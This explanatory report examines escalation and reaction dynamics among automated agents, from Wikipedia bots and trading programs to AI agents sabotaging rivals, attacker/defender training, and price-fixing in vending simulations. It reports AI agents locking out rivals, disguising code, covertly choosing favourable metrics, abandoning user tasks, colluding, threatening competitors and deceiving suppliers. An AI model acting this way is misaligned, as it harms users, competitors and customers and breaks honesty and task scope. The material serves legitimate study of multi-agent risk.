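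Tsvetkova and colleagues found that many pairs of bots reverted each other, while Geiger and Halfaker found that few reverts got an answer. Much of the difference probably comes from the unit of analysis. Tsvetkova and colleagues combined all the reverts between two bots across the whole encyclopedia. Two bots that tidy thousands of pages will each sometimes undo the other's work, on different pages and for unrelated reasons. Geiger and Halfaker looked for a reply on the same page. An analyst of agent logs should likewise check whether a supposed reply concerns the same file or resource.

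The two studies also cover different years, so their figures aren't directly comparable. In March 2013, with the approval of Wikipedia's editors, a bot called Addbot removed other bots' links 146,614 times in 20 days because a new central database had made them unnecessary. That clean-up adds to Geiger and Halfaker's count of harmless reverts but came too late for the original study. It can't explain the redirect repairs, some of which date from the original period.

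Some of the fights were real. Mathbot and FrescoBot had incompatible rules for writing links and undid each other's work 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012. FrescoBot ran only every month or two, so a slow response doesn't rule out a conflict. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that AnomieBOT then restored, and the two made 41 reverts on one page in four days. Even this was not an arms race, because each bot kept repeating the same edit. In Hawkes process terms, each revert triggered about one more, and the exchange could have gone on indefinitely if CyberBot II's developer hadn't switched it off and fixed the bug.

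## Security: agents that attack, defend and obstruct each other

The Wikipedia bots repeated the same edits for months without escalating. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three AI agents, all copies of one model, took much harsher measures while working on the same server.

### Three agents, one program

Anthropic based the experiment on behavior it had seen from agents in real use. Each of the three agents had its own virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer) and was told to rewrite a Python program in another language. The program ran on a fourth machine that all three could reach. Each agent had a different target language, so at most one could succeed. Nobody told the agents about each other. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

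With every model, the agents soon treated each other's work as sabotage and retaliated. They shut rivals out of their accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly stopped the rivals' processes, and disguised their own code as harmless or as a rival's. Anthropic classified a run as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution, while the remaining runs never settled.

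How the runs ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models Anthropic tested settled within two hours.

The 98 per cent figure understates how aggressively Mythos 5 behaved. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic says these models often locked their rivals out before making peace, and that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. A severity score for such a run should therefore record the worst act as well as how the run ended.

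Truces typically began when the agents realised that their rivals were not hostile but had conflicting instructions. They left notes apologising, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program. In one of these, the agent writing in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, reminding itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, which ended the fighting, but the other two agents gave up the task their users had set them.

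### From endings to reaction coefficients

The agents aimed their sabotage at particular rivals, so they were clearly escalating against each other. It's less clear how much they were responding to their rivals' escalation. Anthropic's post reports no reaction coefficients and no run with a passive rival. The tasks were incompatible from the start, so an agent might have gone just as far against a rival that kept installing its own version of the program but never retaliated. All three agents were also copies of one model with nearly the same task, so they may have independently turned to the same tactics at the same stage.

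Using logs Anthropic already has, an analyst could score the acts for severity, then compare agents from different runs to see how much of the resemblance between agents comes from the model and the task. The 120 runs give 7,140 pairs of runs to compare. The analyst could then estimate how strongly each agent's severity responds to that of the other two. If all three agents respond alike, a loop gain above only 0.25 between each pair is enough for a runaway, because each agent reacts to two rivals.

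Two features of the runs would make Richardson's model harder to fit. A lockout in the first half hour leaves a very short record, so the most aggressive runs would contribute the least data. The reaction coefficients also seem to change partway through a run, because agents that had been escalating stopped once they understood the conflict. Richardson's model assumes constant coefficients and can't reproduce that change, so it would make sense to estimate the coefficients separately before and after the agents first communicate.

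Other questions need new runs. Besides the passive rival, the most useful addition would be groups that mix different models, because Anthropic tested each model only against copies of itself. A Mythos 5 agent that makes peace with other Mythos 5 agents may behave differently when two Opus 4.6 agents keep attacking it.

Training could make such conflicts more or less common. Anderson suspects that more aggressive reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, will make agents overeager and cause conflicts even between agents meant to cooperate. If developers also retrain their agents to beat each other, an arms race can continue from one version to the next.

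### Testing against past and future opponents

Suppose one company trains an agent to break into a system and another trains an agent to defend it. Whenever the defender improves, the first company retrains the attacker until it gets through again. After two years, the attacker may succeed as often as it did at the start, although both agents are far better. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

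The usual remedy is to play each version against opponents from other periods. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) recounts that Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed this in 1995 for simulated pursuers and evaders. Biologists do the same with bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. Many microbes survive freezing, so in a time-shift experiment biologists can thaw old samples and pit them against opponents from the past, present and future. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that pairings from the same period may show hardly any change even while both species are adapting, because their adaptations offset each other.

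The next two tables are invented. They give the percentage of attacks that succeed when four successive attackers (A1 to A4) face four successive defenders (D1 to D4). In this one, both sides make real progress:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| A2 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| A3 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| A4 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 30 |

In this one, they go round in circles, and the fourth version of each agent behaves just like the first:

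| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| A2 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| A3 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| A4 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30 |

In both tables, every attacker succeeds 30 per cent of the time against the defender of the same version, 60 per cent against the previous defender and 10 per cent against the next one. The tables differ only when attacker and defender are at least two versions apart. For example, A3 succeeds against D1 80 per cent of the time in the first table but 10 per cent in the second. A developer who checks each new attacker only against the previous defender would see steady improvement in both tables.

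Each column has a single defender, so comparing the numbers down a column shows whether the attackers improved. Comparing the numbers along a row, where the attacker stays the same, shows whether the defenders improved. If the numbers rose down each column but stayed the same along each row, only the attackers would have improved.

Competing agents often cycle, abandoning strategies and later rediscovering similar ones. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress, which is improvement against current opponents, from historical progress, against old opponents, and global progress, against opponents that neither side has met. They write that experiments in which competitors evolve together had shown no long-term global progress, and that cycling was the most common outcome.

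Both patterns occur among microbes. According to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, bacteria and phages in the laboratory more often show steady escalation, whereas phages on horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and less likely to infect those from four months earlier. *Co‐evolutionary dynamics between a defensive microbe and a pathogen* describes a protective bacterium that suppressed a disease-causing one better at its fourth and eighth stages of evolution than at its fifth. The fifth and eighth stages alone would look like progress, but because the fourth was also better than the fifth, the experimenters concluded that the same types were coming and going.

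Real tables are often harder to read than the invented ones. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations to play rock-paper-scissors against each other. In their simplest version, the players returned to the same strategy about every 40 generations, which produced regular stripes in the table. But irregular cycles produce a patchwork that looks the same as random drift. Of 22 published tables of this kind, 10 were patchworks, 8 showed progress, 4 showed no progress and none had regular stripes. Cartlidge and Bullock recommend looking at the strategies as well as the table. With agents, that would mean checking whether the latest attacker has gone back to methods that an earlier one dropped.

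Even the first table doesn't prove an arms race, because both companies might have moved to a better underlying model every six months. To find out, an experimenter would have to keep retraining the attacker while the defender stays at D1.

### Digital Red Queen

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, studied such a race in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share one simulated memory and take turns executing an instruction. Each tries to crash the others, for example by overwriting their code, and the last one running wins.

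A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and edited the warriors. In each round, it made many variants, and a simulator played them against the current opponents. The search grouped the variants by how many processes they started and how much of the memory they used, and kept the best one in each group. The best warrior of the round became the champion and joined the opponents for the next round.

Kumar and colleagues first tried a single round against a fixed opponent, repeating this for each of 294 human-written warriors with 1,000 steps of search each time. Of the human-written warriors, 89 per cent lost to at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28 per cent of them, so most were specialists against the opponent they had trained on.

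They then ran the full process 96 times, each time starting from a different human warrior. After every round, they tested for global progress by playing the champion against 317 human warriors that it hadn't trained on. The average share that the champions beat or tied rose over the rounds, and one evolved warrior beat 80 per cent.

Some trios of champions formed cycles, in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. The number of cycles fell by 77 per cent when each new warrior trained against the last ten champions instead of only the latest. A likely reason is that a warrior that has to beat only the latest champion can succeed with a trick that would lose to the champion before it.

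Over the rounds, champions from separate runs also performed increasingly alike against human-written warriors, although their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs. Within each run, the champions also changed less and less. Kumar and colleagues expected some of this slowdown, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of a growing list of opponents.

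The warriors' rising success against unfamiliar opponents is good evidence that they did more than cycle through strategies. It's weaker evidence that the changing opponents caused the improvement, because each round started with all the earlier champions, so later warriors also benefited from more search. Comparing them with a warrior given the same total amount of search against one fixed opponent would show how much the changing opponents contributed. The old champions also never adapted, so this was a single line of programs competing against its own earlier versions.

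### Attackers and defenders that train together

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to hide a known kind of security flaw in real programs and a defender to review the attacker's changes. The attacker earned a reward only if the changed program still worked and an automated test could exploit the flaw.

Both sides improved against old opponents. The attacker's success rate against the defender from the start of training rose from 19 to 37 per cent, and the defender's accuracy against the starting attacker rose from 62 to 89 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Yet the attacker's success rate against the current defender stayed at about 14 per cent throughout the 1,000 steps of training. This is the Red Queen effect, and anyone who logged only matches between the current attacker and defender would have missed both improvements.

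The study also includes a held-rival test. Before the contest began, the defender scored 59.3 per cent on four applications that it never trained on. Training against an attacker that stayed the same raised this to 60.8 per cent, and training against one that kept improving raised it to 64.8 per cent. So 4.0 points of the 5.5-point gain depended on the attacker's improvement. This is much better evidence of reaction than both sides' scores rising, but it only covers the defender's response to the attacker. The training also rewarded each side for beating the other, so we can't infer from this result how strongly rival companies respond to each other.

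As a further check, Pahwa and colleagues applied a test similar to Granger causality to the two sides' strategies. They found a link well above chance, but they acknowledge that a trend common to both sides could also produce this link.

In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved attacks that mislead AI search agents. In one experiment they kept the defence fixed for three rounds, and the agents' accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points between the first and third rounds in all seven combinations of model and question set. The attacks were improving even though the defence did not change. Three rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would have levelled off.

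Wang and colleagues also played three successive attackers against three successive defenders on a set of 100 questions. These are the search agent's accuracy scores, in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

| | First defender | Second defender | Third defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker | 22 | 20 | 28 |
| Second attacker | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Third attacker | 21 | 18 | 23 |

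The third attacker did better than the first against every defender, but only by 1, 2 and 5 points. A score of about 20 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so these differences could reflect progress, cycling or chance.

### The arms race ratio

A table of versions can show that both sides improved, but not which side gets more for its effort. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, proposes an "arms race ratio", R, to measure this. R is the rise in the probability of a break-in from one more unit of attacking effort, divided by the fall from one more unit of defending effort. When R is above 1, the attacker's next unit has the larger effect.

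Bono calculates R from a formula for the probability of a break-in, q:

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

Here a and d are the two sides' investments in AI, and q₀ is the probability of a break-in before either has invested. The multiplier h(a) starts at 1 and rises as AI makes the attacks more potent. The effectiveness of each unit of defence, δ(a), falls as the attacker learns to evade it, a loss Bono calls the adversarial discount. The term s measures how much useful information the defender's monitoring provides.

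Before either side invests, R = α/(δ₀s), where α is the rate at which h first rises and δ₀ is the starting value of δ. If q₀ = 0.2, α = 0.5, δ₀ = 1 and s = 2, then R = 0.25, so the defender's first unit of investment has four times the effect of the attacker's. The defender's unit cuts the probability of a break-in from 20 to 7.7 per cent.

But the defender's advantage doesn't last. Suppose δ(a) is 1/(1 + 0.5a), so evasion initially reduces the defence's effectiveness at a rate of 0.5 per unit of attack. After the defender's first unit, R has risen to 1.25, because a second unit of defence would reduce the risk by less than the first and the attacker now has some defence to undermine. That first unit was still worthwhile, since break-ins are much rarer than before.

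A defender usually has several systems to protect, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. With N of them, the starting ratio becomes:

R₀ = αN^ρ / (δ₀s[1 + γ(N − 1)])

The number ρ is 1 if the defender must divide a fixed monitoring capacity among the systems, and 0 if capacity grows with their number. The number γ measures how much warning signs on one system help to detect attacks on another. With ten systems, ρ = 1 and the other numbers as before, R₀ is 2.5 if the defender shares no information between systems (γ = 0), 0.89 if γ = 0.2, and 0.25 if it shares everything (γ = 1). Bono concludes that sharing warning signs matters more than the amount each side spends. The conclusion depends on several simplifications, including that all the systems are alike and that γ is fixed in advance at no cost.

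R compares what each side's effort achieves, while the loop gain measures how strongly the sides react to each other. If neither side reacts to the other, the loop gain is zero, but R could still be 5. Bono shows that, under certain conditions, the race settles from any starting point, and it can settle with a high R and heavy spending on both sides.

Bono's model also has a loop gain, the product of the slopes of the two sides' best-response curves. The defender's best response always rises with the attacker's investment. The attacker's best response may first rise with the defender's investment, because there is more defence to undermine, and then fall as attacks stop being worthwhile. Where it falls, more defence leads to less attack and the loop gain is negative. An R above 1 therefore shouldn't be read as a warning of a runaway race.

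Unlike the loop gain, R also depends on the units used to measure effort. If an analyst counts attacking effort in hundreds of dollars and defending effort in thousands, R will be a tenth of what it would be with both in thousands. The dividing line at 1 is meaningful only if both sides' efforts are in the same unit, such as dollars of computing time.

### Data that could supply the numbers

Bono's paper is purely theoretical, and the results reported from contests between attacking and defending agents are mostly success rates. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes between teams of agents. Each team defended one machine and attacked the other team's identical machine. Defending agents fixed at least one weakness in 54 per cent of cases, and attacking agents gained access in 28 per cent. But defenders fixed a weakness while keeping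 their services fully available in only 24 per cent of cases, and did so without attackers gaining access in 15 per cent. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28 per cent.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports success rates of 20 to 40 per cent in similar matches, with defence weaker than attack. The two studies' results may differ partly because they define a successful defence differently. Both studies used models from 2025, so the rates are probably out of date.

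Success rates measured at a single pair of budgets can't give R, because R depends on how those rates change when one side's effort changes. Suppose attackers succeed in 30 per cent of runs when both sides have the same budget. If doubling the attacker's budget raises this to 38 per cent, and doubling only the defender's lowers it to 26 per cent, R is the 8-point rise divided by the 4-point fall, or about 2. Just distinguishing that 4-point fall from chance would take about 1,000 runs at each setting.

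The experimenter would also have to check that the defence was what stopped the attacks. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, tested a deliberately minimal defence for a language model over 30 rounds. The defence had a perfect score because no attack succeeded, but it had blocked nothing, since the model refused all 30 attacks by itself. Shen and colleagues therefore record separately the rounds in which the defence blocked the attack. In those rounds, they still generate the model's response, without delivering it, to see how strong the attack was.

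The study by Pahwa and colleagues comes closest to supplying both numbers. They played attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages, with 120 attempts for each pairing. On average, the choice of attacker changed the success rate by up to 33 percentage points and the choice of defender by up to 31. Both sides had the same number of training updates, so a crude estimate of R, with training as the unit of effort, is 33/31, or about 1.1, which is indistinguishable from 1 given the sampling error. This estimate also averages over all of training, whereas Bono's R can change at every step.

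To measure the loop gain, an experimenter would need to run held-rival tests in both directions, training each new attacker or defender against a frozen opponent until it stopped improving. Pahwa and colleagues' comparison of a fixed attacker with an improving one is a first step towards the defender's half of this measurement.

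## Trading, pricing and competition for shared resources

Stock exchanges keep better records of trading programs than anyone has of attacking and defending agents. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, studied about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, with times accurate to a millionth of a second. The messages cover 43 trading days in 2015 and the shares of Britain's 350 largest listed companies. They include failed orders, which most market data leave out.

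### Races won by millionths of a second

Suppose a firm is offering shares at £10.00 when the price of a closely related investment jumps. The shares are now worth about £10.02, and every fast trader can see it. Three rivals send orders to buy at £10.00, while the firm sends a message to cancel its offer. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive succeeds and the rest fail. Traders call this contest latency arbitrage.

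Ordinary market data would show one purchase at £10.00 and no sign of a race. The message data also show the two buyers whose orders arrived too late, and the exchange's reply to the firm that it was too late to cancel.

Aquilina and colleagues count a set of messages as a race if it meets four conditions:

1. At least two traders act on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market. Two trading desks at one firm count as two traders.
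2. Either they all try to take the offer, or some try to take it while others try to cancel it.
3. At least one attempt succeeds and at least one fails.
4. They act at the same time.

The last condition is the hardest to apply, because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant. Aquilina and colleagues therefore checked whether the second trader could have been responding to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 millionths of a second to process a message and report the result, and the fastest traders needed at least another 29 millionths to respond to that report. A message that arrives within about 180 millionths of a second of another therefore can't be a response to it. The researchers calculated this limit separately for each race and capped it at 500 millionths of a second.

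By this definition, the average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the median was 46 millionths. A stock's races lasted 0.043 seconds a day in total but accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume. In about 4 per cent of races, the winning message reached the exchange after the first losing one but won because of random delays in the exchange's computers.

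Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and the losses. The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money a second later. But races were so frequent that Aquilina and colleagues estimated their total value at about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

The totals depend on what counts as the same time. When the researchers tried fixed limits from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds, the worldwide estimate ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. With the 3-millisecond limit, races made up 44 per cent of FTSE 100 trading volume, but that limit probably also lets in some traders who were responding to the first trade.

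### The prize and the arms race

The timing rule is designed to exclude any message that could be a response to another, so the traders in a race are all reacting to the same outside event, and none of these races is an arms race in itself. If there is an arms race, it is in what firms spend to get faster. They have spent money on microwave links between cities, undersea cables, custom hardware, and sites next to exchanges or even on their roofs.

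Aquilina and colleagues measured the profits available from being fast, but not what firms spent on speed. They infer the arms race from an earlier model by Budish, Cramton and Shim. In that model, someone wins each race even if every firm has identical equipment, so each firm can always gain by becoming slightly faster than the others. The London results fit the model well, because the same few firms kept winning and losing to each other while slower firms hardly competed. However, nine weeks of messages can't show that one firm bought a faster link because another had, and firms might have upgraded because better equipment became available.

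An analyst could distinguish these explanations with several years of messages and the dates of the upgrades. If one of the six firms opened a faster route, its share of wins should jump. If the others then upgraded sooner than they otherwise would have, they were reacting to it.

Evidence from after 2015 is thinner. Traders used to measure the speed race in thousandths of a second, but by 2021 they measured it in millionths and even billionths, so some of them had kept investing in speed. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prize rose to $7 billion in 2020, but they got that figure by applying the relationships they found in 2015 to an unusually busy year, so it isn't evidence that the races themselves had changed.

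The timing rule may be more useful for AI agents than the dollar figures. Suppose an agent built on a language model never takes less than four seconds to read a message and act on it. If it locks a file two seconds after its rival locks one, it can't be retaliating for that lock, whereas after six seconds it might be. An analyst could discard actions that came too soon to be reactions before estimating a reaction coefficient. The cut-off has to be the agent's fastest possible response time, because a cut-off at its average response time would exclude some real reactions.

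### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs reacted to each other on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two US market regulators, published the official account that September. It begins with a mutual fund company that used an automated program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program targeted sales equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

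Fast traders bought many of these contracts and soon tried to get rid of them, largely by selling to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's total, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. This trading raised the market's volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

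This was a feedback loop. If each contract the program sold led to m contracts of trading within a minute, the program would sell another 0.09m contracts in the next minute, so the loop gain was 0.09m. The loop could sustain itself only if m was more than about 11. A contract that fast traders passed around every few seconds would reach that level within a minute.

The futures price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The regulators thought the pause had eased the pressure to sell and given buyers time to return. This is plausible, and the timing is striking, but it was one pause on one day, and nobody can know what the price would have done without it.

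People still disagree about the cause. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the fund's orders were only a small part of the trading at the time. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the trading records of individual accounts and found that the fastest traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. If so, these traders also reacted to one another on ordinary days, and 6 May was different because of unusually heavy selling. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, the following year. These explanations don't exclude each other, because Sarao's orders could have weakened the market before the fund's program made prices collapse.

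The crash was more like the Amazon book example than a naval race, because each program followed its own rule and none was building up to beat another.

### Thirty requests a second

The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue also wasted nearly all their requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. A single program polling 30 times a second would need 22 hours to send 2.4 million requests, so the agents must have run many such programs at once or left them running for a very long time.

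The log has to include refused requests, because accepted jobs alone wouldn't show any of this, just as completed trades don't show who lost a race.

Earlier versions of the polling scripts could help show whether the agents were racing. If an agent's first script polled once a second and the agent shortened the delay each time it lost a slot, it was probably reacting to competition. If the first version already polled 30 times a second, the agent never escalated. A held-rival test could then confirm any reaction.

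Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents could agree on rules might prevent such floods, but cautions that this depends on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. In a market, such a forum could also let competitors collude.

### When calm prices are a bad sign

In a Bertrand game, several sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Each seller can take the others' customers by charging slightly less, so the price should fall close to cost. Anthropic ran the game with three to eight agents, told each to maximise its own profit and gave them all the same wholesale price.

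When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

A detector that looks only for escalation would score both versions as peaceful.

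Matching also explains why a cartel's prices can be so steady. The two Amazon sellers drove their prices up because the product of their multipliers was more than 1. Sellers that copy each other's prices exactly have multipliers of 1, so the price stays where it is, whether at cost or far above it.

Comparing the price with the cost is therefore a better check than seeing whether prices move, because prices can be steady whether margins are high or low. Suppose three sellers pay $10 for an item, charge $15 and share 30 customers equally. Each earns $50 a round. A seller that cut its price to $14.99 would win all 30 customers and earn $149.70, so something other than immediate profit must be keeping its price at $15. If all three charged $10.01, each would earn only ten cents a round, and undercutting by another cent would earn nothing.

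A high price isn't proof of a cartel, though. The seller may be bad at setting prices, or copies of one model may settle on the same price without seeing each other's prices. The experimenter can test for the second possibility by hiding the listings board. If the prices still match, the agents were not coordinating through the board.

The experimenter can also control one seller for one round and cut its price to $14. Cartel members are likely to punish the cut, perhaps by dropping to $11 for a few rounds, and then return to $15 once that seller does. Inattentive sellers will stay at $15. Sellers that were willing to compete but had not yet started will undercut the $14, and the price will keep falling. Outside a laboratory, an analyst would instead have to look for occasions when a seller cut its price by accident or to clear old stock.

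### Agents that run vending machines

Simulated shops give agents more ways to compete. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI agent evaluation company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. Vending-Bench Arena puts several models at the same location, where they can email and trade with each other. The web page *Andon Labs*, about the company's work for Anthropic, quotes Arena instructions that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. This makes the game harsher than an ordinary market, because an agent can survive by harming a rival as well as by earning more.

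Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 joined a price-fixing agreement and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. The model often threatened other agents with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price. In one message it warned that a rival "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". The threat of a race kept prices high, so an analyst would find a conflict by scoring the messages for hostility but not by looking only at prices.

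A high price can also have an innocent explanation. In some cases, Opus 4.8 charged much more for a Coke than its competitors did and kept the price high even after sales stopped, describing this as "premium positioning".

In five Arena games reported in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten, so the evidence for a difference is fairly weak. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and a larger share of them were about coordination.

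These cartels could collapse quickly. In a later game, where all the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes. It gave up one cent of the 65-cent profit on each bottle for a chance to take most of the customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. An agent that makes more truces has more to break, so the share each model broke would be a fairer comparison.

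An agent can also gain power over a rival's prices without a pricing agreement. Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier to control what the competitor charged. An analyst who looked only at shop prices would not see this until the rival had become dependent, so they would also need the supply deals and emails.

By September 2026 collusion had disappeared from at least one set of games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of those three models colluded, although all of them deceived suppliers. Each model ran the business alone six times and then played four Arena games against the other two. These were the average final balances:

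| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Three machines at one location have to share customers, which would lower the balances in the last column even if no model cut a price, so that column doesn't measure the cost of competing alone. Replacing two of the models with machines that keep their prices fixed would show how much of the loss came from sharing. Varying those fixed prices between runs would turn the games into a held-rival test.

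### Taking the business training away

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 explains that the company trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, but left this training out of Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct. In single-player Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.8 no longer misbehaved as Opus 4.7 had, but it was easier for others to cheat and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high.

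Anthropic reports that Andon Labs found no clear cases of the earlier misconduct, while Andon Labs' own post says that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. The accounts are compatible because Anthropic was describing the single-player game, which has no rival sellers to collude with. A developer that tested only that version would have missed the price-fixing.

It is harder to say how much the missing training reduced earnings. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, the final balance fell from $10,937 for Opus 4.7 to $2,992 for Opus 4.8. At the lower "High" setting, it fell only from $7,971 to $5,787. Andon Labs suspects that, at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it kept filling its working memory and had to condense its notes, losing track of earlier events. That would account for much of the larger drop. The two models presumably differed in other ways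 too, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the training. To isolate it, Anthropic would have to train two models that differed only in whether they received the business training, and test both against the same rivals.

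## Negotiation and crisis bargaining between language models

Claude Opus 4.8 was bargaining when it threatened a rival vending machine with a price war. Such a threat may bring a concession, a counter-threat or no reply. If threats mostly bring counter-threats, a negotiation can become an arms race.

Researchers treated bargaining as a reaction process long before language models existed. Political scientists applied Richardson's approach to arms talks, including the American and Soviet negotiations that led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. An equation of this kind for negotiator A might be:

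Aₜ = a + m·Aₜ₋₁ + k·Bₜ₋₁

Here Aₜ is the toughness of A's move in round t, measured on a severity scale or by how little A concedes, and Bₜ₋₁ is the toughness of B's previous move. The number m is the share of A's toughness that carries over from one round to the next, and a is the toughness A would add whatever B did. If k is positive, A answers threats with threats and concessions with concessions. If k is negative, A presses harder when B gives way, perhaps because A takes a concession as a sign of weakness.

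If B's toughness stays constant, A's toughness settles k/(1 − m) points higher for each extra point of B's. If m is 0.5 and k is 0.3 for both sides, each settled response is 0.6 and the loop gain is 0.36, the same as for the two agents competing for server slots. If B's k were −0.3, the loop gain would be −0.36. B would then soften as A got tougher, and there would be no race.

Matching concessions don't prove that two agents are reacting to each other, just as rising military budgets don't prove that two countries are. If a seller opens at $120 and drops the price by $5 a round, while a buyer opens at $80 and raises the offer by $5 a round, they meet at $100 after four rounds. But each may have been following its own schedule. Holding the seller's price fixed for two rounds would show whether the buyer responds or keeps raising its offer by $5.

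### Haggling over prices and refunds

A single negotiation between language models can be too short for fitting the equation. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents playing a buyer and a seller in a supply chain bargained for an average of 2.98 rounds, although game theory predicted 1.25. Three rounds give each side about two replies, but the equation has three unknowns, so an analyst would have to pool many negotiations. When the buyer moved first, the extra rounds came from haggling over the price after the opening offer had largely fixed the quantity, so they weren't necessarily a contest of toughness.

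Opening offers can matter more than replies. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents could work out what the other side valued but did not reliably use that knowledge to get something valuable in return. Their final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared models with people in negotiations where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 was acceptable to both sides. When the negotiators could exchange only numbers, every model playing the buyer opened at $225,000, while people opened nearer the middle. If openings are this rigid and determine the deal, there is little room for an arms race.

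Some agents react because they are instructed to. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of buying agents, instructs the buyer to judge whether the seller is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive and to adjust its rate of concession accordingly. A positive k in this test would partly measure how well the model follows instructions. The reaction would still be real, and a company might well give its own buying agent similar instructions, but rewording them could make the reaction disappear.

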